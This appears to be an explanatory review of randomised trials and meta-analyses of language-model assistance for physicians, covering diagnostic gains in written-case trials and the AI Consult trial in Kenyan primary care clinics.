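| What the AI displays and how it enters the decision | Up to three diagnoses with reasons; the doctor decides |
| How researchers will find and analyse the AI's errors | Two blinded doctors review every case where the AI and the reference standard disagree |
| The minimum use, and the response if it is lower | If more than a quarter of doctors open it in under half of their cases in any month, the team visits them |
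| Which AI tools the clinician-only arm may use, and how researchers will check | None; a question after each case; a 4-point margin to allow for 20% contamination |
| Clinicians' earlier use of similar tools | A questionnaire before randomisation, with separate randomisation of regular users |
| How researchers will count correct diagnoses that became wrong | A provisional diagnosis in a random tenth of cases |
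| The main analysis and the subgroups | All randomised patients by assigned arm; one subgroup comparison, juniors against seniors |
| How researchers will record changes to the plan | Dated entries in the public register, with a note of who had seen the data |

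## What trials of language-model assistance have found

Most trials of LLM assistance have given physicians written cases. In the written-case trials below, AI raised scores by 2 to 21 percentage points. A much larger trial with real patients in Kenya found higher-rated diagnoses with AI but no clear improvement in patient outcomes.

### GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot

In a trial in late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 through the standard ChatGPT interface. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

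Physicians with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it (confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 8 points, which is the upper limit of the interval, so the result is good evidence against a large benefit but not against a moderate one.

Surviving transcripts show that at least 22 of the 25 physicians with access to the chatbot used it. However, they wrote their own questions, while the researchers tested GPT-4 working alone with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The 92% also comes from only three runs on six cases, and the interval for GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians is 2 to 30 points.

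Goh's group then tested GPT-4 on decisions about treatment and next steps, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

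Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. The rubric favoured longer answers because it gave credit for correct points and deducted nothing for wrong ones. Every extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. After adjustment for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment probably overcorrects, because a physician who adopts a useful suggestion from GPT-4 has to write it down. The longer answers do not seem to have been more dangerous. Reviewers saw a medium or high likelihood of harm in 12.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 14.3% without it.

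### A chatbot that compares its answer with the physician's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), asked whether a better-designed tool would help more. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions rather than retraining it. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then set out where the two agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis and invited discussion.

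The trial used the same cases and scoring as the 2023 trial of diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answer first.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
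| AI alone | 87% | |

The 75% appears to come from the answers that the 43 clinicians gave before they saw the AI, since both sets contain 146 cases. If so, the 6.8-point gain is a before-and-after difference and includes any improvement from a second look alone. The 9.9-point gain comes from comparing separate, randomly assigned groups, but the clinicians who answered first knew that AI help was coming and may have put less work into an answer they expected to revise.

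Everett and colleagues compare these gains with the 2-point gain in the 2023 trial and attribute the difference to the tool's design, because unaided clinicians scored about the same in both trials, as did GPT-4 alone. This is plausible, but the trials involved different clinicians. The gains of 9.9 and 2 points differ by 7.9 points, with an interval from about 0 to 16.

Among the 146 cases where the clinician answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12 after the clinician saw the AI's analysis.

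The trial did not establish whether clinicians do better when they see the AI first or second. Overall scores differed by 3 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

One possible reason is that the AI leaned towards the clinician's answer when it received that answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician went first and 3% of the others. A trial of this arrangement should have the AI produce its list before it receives the clinician's, because a second opinion that repeats the first is of little use.

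### GPT-5.4 and plans for real consultations

The randomised study by Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in April 2026. Its 101 physicians were generalists, and its 100 cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The physicians wrote a full plan for each case, including tests, medicines, advice to the patient and follow-up, so the study measured more than diagnosis.

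Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in advance for benefit and harm. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes) and precision (the share of the plan's actions that are appropriate). Each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on how serious an error would be.

Suppose a case has two appropriate actions of weight 24 and two of weight 8. A physician who lists one of the first pair and both of the second, and nothing inappropriate, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40/64, or 62.5%. The one omission lowers the F1 score from 100% to 77%. Omissions also matter in practice, because they made up more than 80% of the severe errors in plans that AI systems wrote by themselves.

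Physicians scored significantly higher both with GPT-5.4 and with tools of their choice than without AI. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone.

In the transcripts, physicians who consulted the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and it often suggested appropriate actions that they left out of their plans. Physicians also listed appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

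That calculation overstates the benefit of accepting everything. The specialists rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so an unnecessary but harmless test lowered the score only a little. Clinicians in a real clinic also need time to carry out a longer plan.

Physicians may also have scored lower partly because they left out obvious follow-up steps that an LLM would spell out. An LLM graded the plans, and it often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. However, Wu and colleagues asked both physicians and LLMs for complete plans, in nearly identical words.

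### RaDaR and rare diseases

The largest gain in a written-case trial was in diagnosing rare diseases, which most physicians have never seen. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RaDaR, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The trial recruited 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals in January 2026, and 76 finished.

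Each physician first diagnosed five cases from memory, then diagnosed them again using either an internet search alone or an internet search and RaDaR.

| Correct diagnoses | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| With the assigned help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Change | +16.5 points | +36.1 points |

The uplift is the difference between the two assisted scores, 21.4 points (interval 11.2 to 31.7). The groups scored about the same in the first round, and subtracting the small difference between them leaves 19.6 points. A study without a control group would have exaggerated the uplift by reporting the RaDaR physicians' full gain of 36 points over their own first-round scores. Physicians who only searched the internet and looked again gained 16.5 points.

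The analysis left out the eight physicians who did not finish. If the trial randomised 42 physicians to each arm, as planned, six of the eight were in the RaDaR arm and two in the other. Even if all eight had scored zero, the uplift would still be about 16 points.

For every 100 diagnoses, RaDaR reduced the wrong ones from 72 to 51 but raised the confidently wrong ones from about 20 to 33. The RaDaR arm gave 91 wrong answers out of 180, and physicians rated their confidence as high or very high in 60 of them. The other arm gave 144 wrong answers out of 200, 39 of them with high confidence. This is worrying because a patient with a rare disease may be worse off with a confident wrong diagnosis than with an admission of doubt, since the physician may stop looking.

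All the cases were of rare diseases and came from one leading Beijing hospital. Physicians in ordinary practice would also use such a tool for patients with common illnesses, and the trial cannot show how often this would lead to needless tests.

### The average across studies

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* and found an effect of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). An update covers 42 studies published up to June 2026, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), and its pooled effect was 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27).

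The unit is Hedges' *g*, which lets researchers combine studies that score diagnoses on different scales. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of 0.22 puts the average physician with an LLM ahead of 59% of physicians without one. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common conversion multiplies *g* by 1.81 to get the log odds ratio. If 60% of diagnoses are right without an LLM, a *g* of 0.22 corresponds to about 69% with one.

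Tretow and colleagues write that the size of the benefit "varied substantially", and the trials above bear this out:

| Trial | Uplift in points | Approximate uplift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| The later GPT-4 trial, treatment and next steps | 6.5 | 0.40 |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 6.8 | 0.42 |
| Chen and colleagues, rare diseases | 21.4 | 0.45 |
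| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 9.9 | 0.61 |

The figures for Everett and colleagues rely on the standard deviation that Goh's group used for the same cases. The figure for rare diseases counts each answer as one observation. Averaging each physician's five answers, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the spread of the scores and gives 0.96 for the same benefit. So some of the variation between studies in a pooled analysis may come from how each study measured the spread.

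The narrow interval from 0.18 to 0.27 is for the average effect, and the effect in any one hospital could fall well outside it. If the true effects differ between settings with a standard deviation of 0.2, 95% of settings would have an effect between about −0.17 and 0.61, and the LLM would make diagnosis worse in roughly one in seven. More studies would narrow the interval for the average but would not reduce the variation between settings.

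Yesil Science notes that most of the pooled studies were preprints or simulations, so the average is weak evidence about busy clinics. The update also shows no sign yet that the benefit is growing quickly, though studies published by June 2026 often tested models that were a year or two old.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested an LLM during ordinary consultations from April to July 2025 at 16 private Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of the patients there. The researchers randomised 103 of these officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult.

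AI Consult runs GPT-4o inside the clinic's record system. It reads what the clinician types and, without being prompted, shows a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The clinician can follow or ignore the advice. In the control arm, the same record system ran with the tool switched off.

The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which arm each patient was in telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two family physicians, also blinded, judged each reported event.

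The researchers expected treatment to fail in 2% of control patients and sized the trial to detect a fall to 1%. Allowing for a design effect of 1.5, they aimed for 9,000 patients. They enrolled 9,691 and analysed 9,347. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the AI, although its interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, included 1.

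### Why the odds ratio points the other way

The likely explanation is that the two arms had different mixes of clinics. Randomising clinicians across the whole network left some clinics with nearly all their patients in one arm. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI arm's patients, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was.

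An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 3,000 patients (1.0%) | 15 in 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 60 in 1,500 (4.0%) | 90 in 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both | 90 in 4,500 (2.0%) | 105 in 5,000 (2.1%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but total failures are higher with AI because most AI patients went to clinic B, where failures were more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis allowed for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it relied largely on comparisons within clinics.

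The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it deserves some caution because adjustment changed its direction. It depends on the statistical model, and at clinics like Kawangware there was little to compare. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is less impressive than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have avoided most of the problem.

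The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was too small to confirm a benefit of that size. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial like this one has about a 27% chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance would require about 40,000 patients.

### Whether the tool was shown to be safe

Agweyu and colleagues describe LLM assistance as safe in their abstract, but in the discussion they warn that the data provide little information about rare harms and that uncertainty remains "without a prespecified noninferiority or safety framework".

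Setting a margin would have required deciding how many extra treatment failures were acceptable. Under MASAI's margin, a 20% increase, applied here to the odds ratio, the adjusted result would have passed because its upper limit is 1.08. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08 with an upper limit of about 1.43, which would have failed even before allowing for clustering. The verdict would thus have depended on the adjustment, which is a reason to fix both the margin and the statistical model in advance.

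The result is slightly less certain because the researchers could not reach 61 patients in the AI-assisted arm and 29 in the other for follow-up. If treatment had failed in a fifth of these patients, total failures would have been about 114 and 100.

A configuration error in the record system also switched AI Consult on for some control clinicians for a time, and the researchers recorded 45 resulting protocol violations. These affected about 1% of control patients, so the error could have diluted any true effect by only about 1%. Clinicians in the two arms worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, and the effect of this is harder to measure.

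### Better-rated diagnoses, but not better detection

Physicians rated the clinicians' records for 2,000 of the consultations. The odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult (interval 1.28 to 2.36). If 60% of diagnoses without AI had earned a good rating, this odds ratio would correspond to about 72% with AI. Ratings for the treatment plan and for the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts.

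According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), the raters did not know whether the clinician had used AI. But they judged written records, and a well-argued note can make the same diagnosis look more appropriate. The tool prompted clinicians to complete their records and let them copy its text into them.

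The researchers also compared diagnosis rates for particular conditions, where writing style matters less. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI Consult and 5.5% without it (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.67 to 1.08). For acute malnutrition in young children, the rates were 38% with AI Consult and 36% without it. These comparisons are imprecise, but they do not suggest that clinicians found much more disease with AI Consult.

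### The earlier study of the same tool

Before the trial, Penda and OpenAI tested an almost identical version of AI Consult in a study of 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a quality improvement study. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and independent physicians reviewed the records for errors.

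Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 fewer per 100. Together with the 16% reduction, this implies that the diagnostic error rate fell from about 35 per 100 visits to 29. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

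The two studies' results are more alike than their headlines suggest. Both found better clinical records with AI assistance and estimated about 5 fewer poor outcomes per 1,000 patients, though they defined those outcomes differently and neither could rule out no difference. The trial is the stronger evidence on patient outcomes because the researchers randomised the clinicians, followed patients systematically and had blinded physicians judge the events. OpenAI staff co-wrote the earlier study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

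In the earlier study, the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, which suggests that the effect may depend on use. The researchers added no incentives in the trial because they wanted to see what happened in routine care.

### Explanations for the small gains

The best-supported explanation is that clinicians make weak use of good advice. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher alone than the physicians who used them for diagnosis and for consultation plans, and Wu and colleagues could see in the transcripts which suggestions physicians had left out. In Kenya, a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

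The results of Everett and colleagues suggest that a tool that makes disagreements explicit can help physicians use more of the good advice. Following every suggestion would not be a solution, because physicians readily accept planted errors.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now well out of date, and a better model would make fewer mistakes. However, the model's age explains little of the result in the 2023 trial of diagnosis, because GPT-4 alone already scored 18 points higher than unaided physicians. The gap also did not close with GPT-5.4. In Kenya, a newer model might have caught problems that GPT-4o marked green. The review of red alerts could not detect those problems.

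**High baseline care.** Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback. The clinicians had also used an earlier version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits since February 2024, so some in the control arm had probably learned from it. In the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned what triggered one. Still, physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

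The trials using written cases also leave it unclear whether physicians gain more when their starting scores are lower. Physicians gained most on rare diseases, where their starting score was 28%, but the two trials that used the same diagnostic cases had quite different gains even though both had starting scores of about 75%.

In primary care, the effects of easy cases and insensitive endpoints are hard to separate. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes very little. When 98% of patients recover without a treatment failure, even a perfect tool could prevent failures only in the other 2%.

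As a rough calculation, suppose treatment fails in 4% of visits with a diagnostic error and 1% of the others. If AI Consult reduces errors from 34.5 to 29 per 100 visits, as in the earlier study, the overall failure rate falls only from 2.03% to 1.87%. Detecting that difference would take about 164,000 patients per arm with the trial's design effect. On these assumptions, a trial of 9,691 patients would almost certainly miss the health benefit, even though the tool could prevent one diagnostic error in every 18 visits.

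A trial could enrol fewer patients if it chose those for whom a wrong diagnosis matters more. If treatment failed in 20% of visits with an error and 5% of visits without one, a trial would need about 30,000 patients per arm to detect the effect of the same reduction in errors. That is still more than six times as many as the Kenyan trial had.
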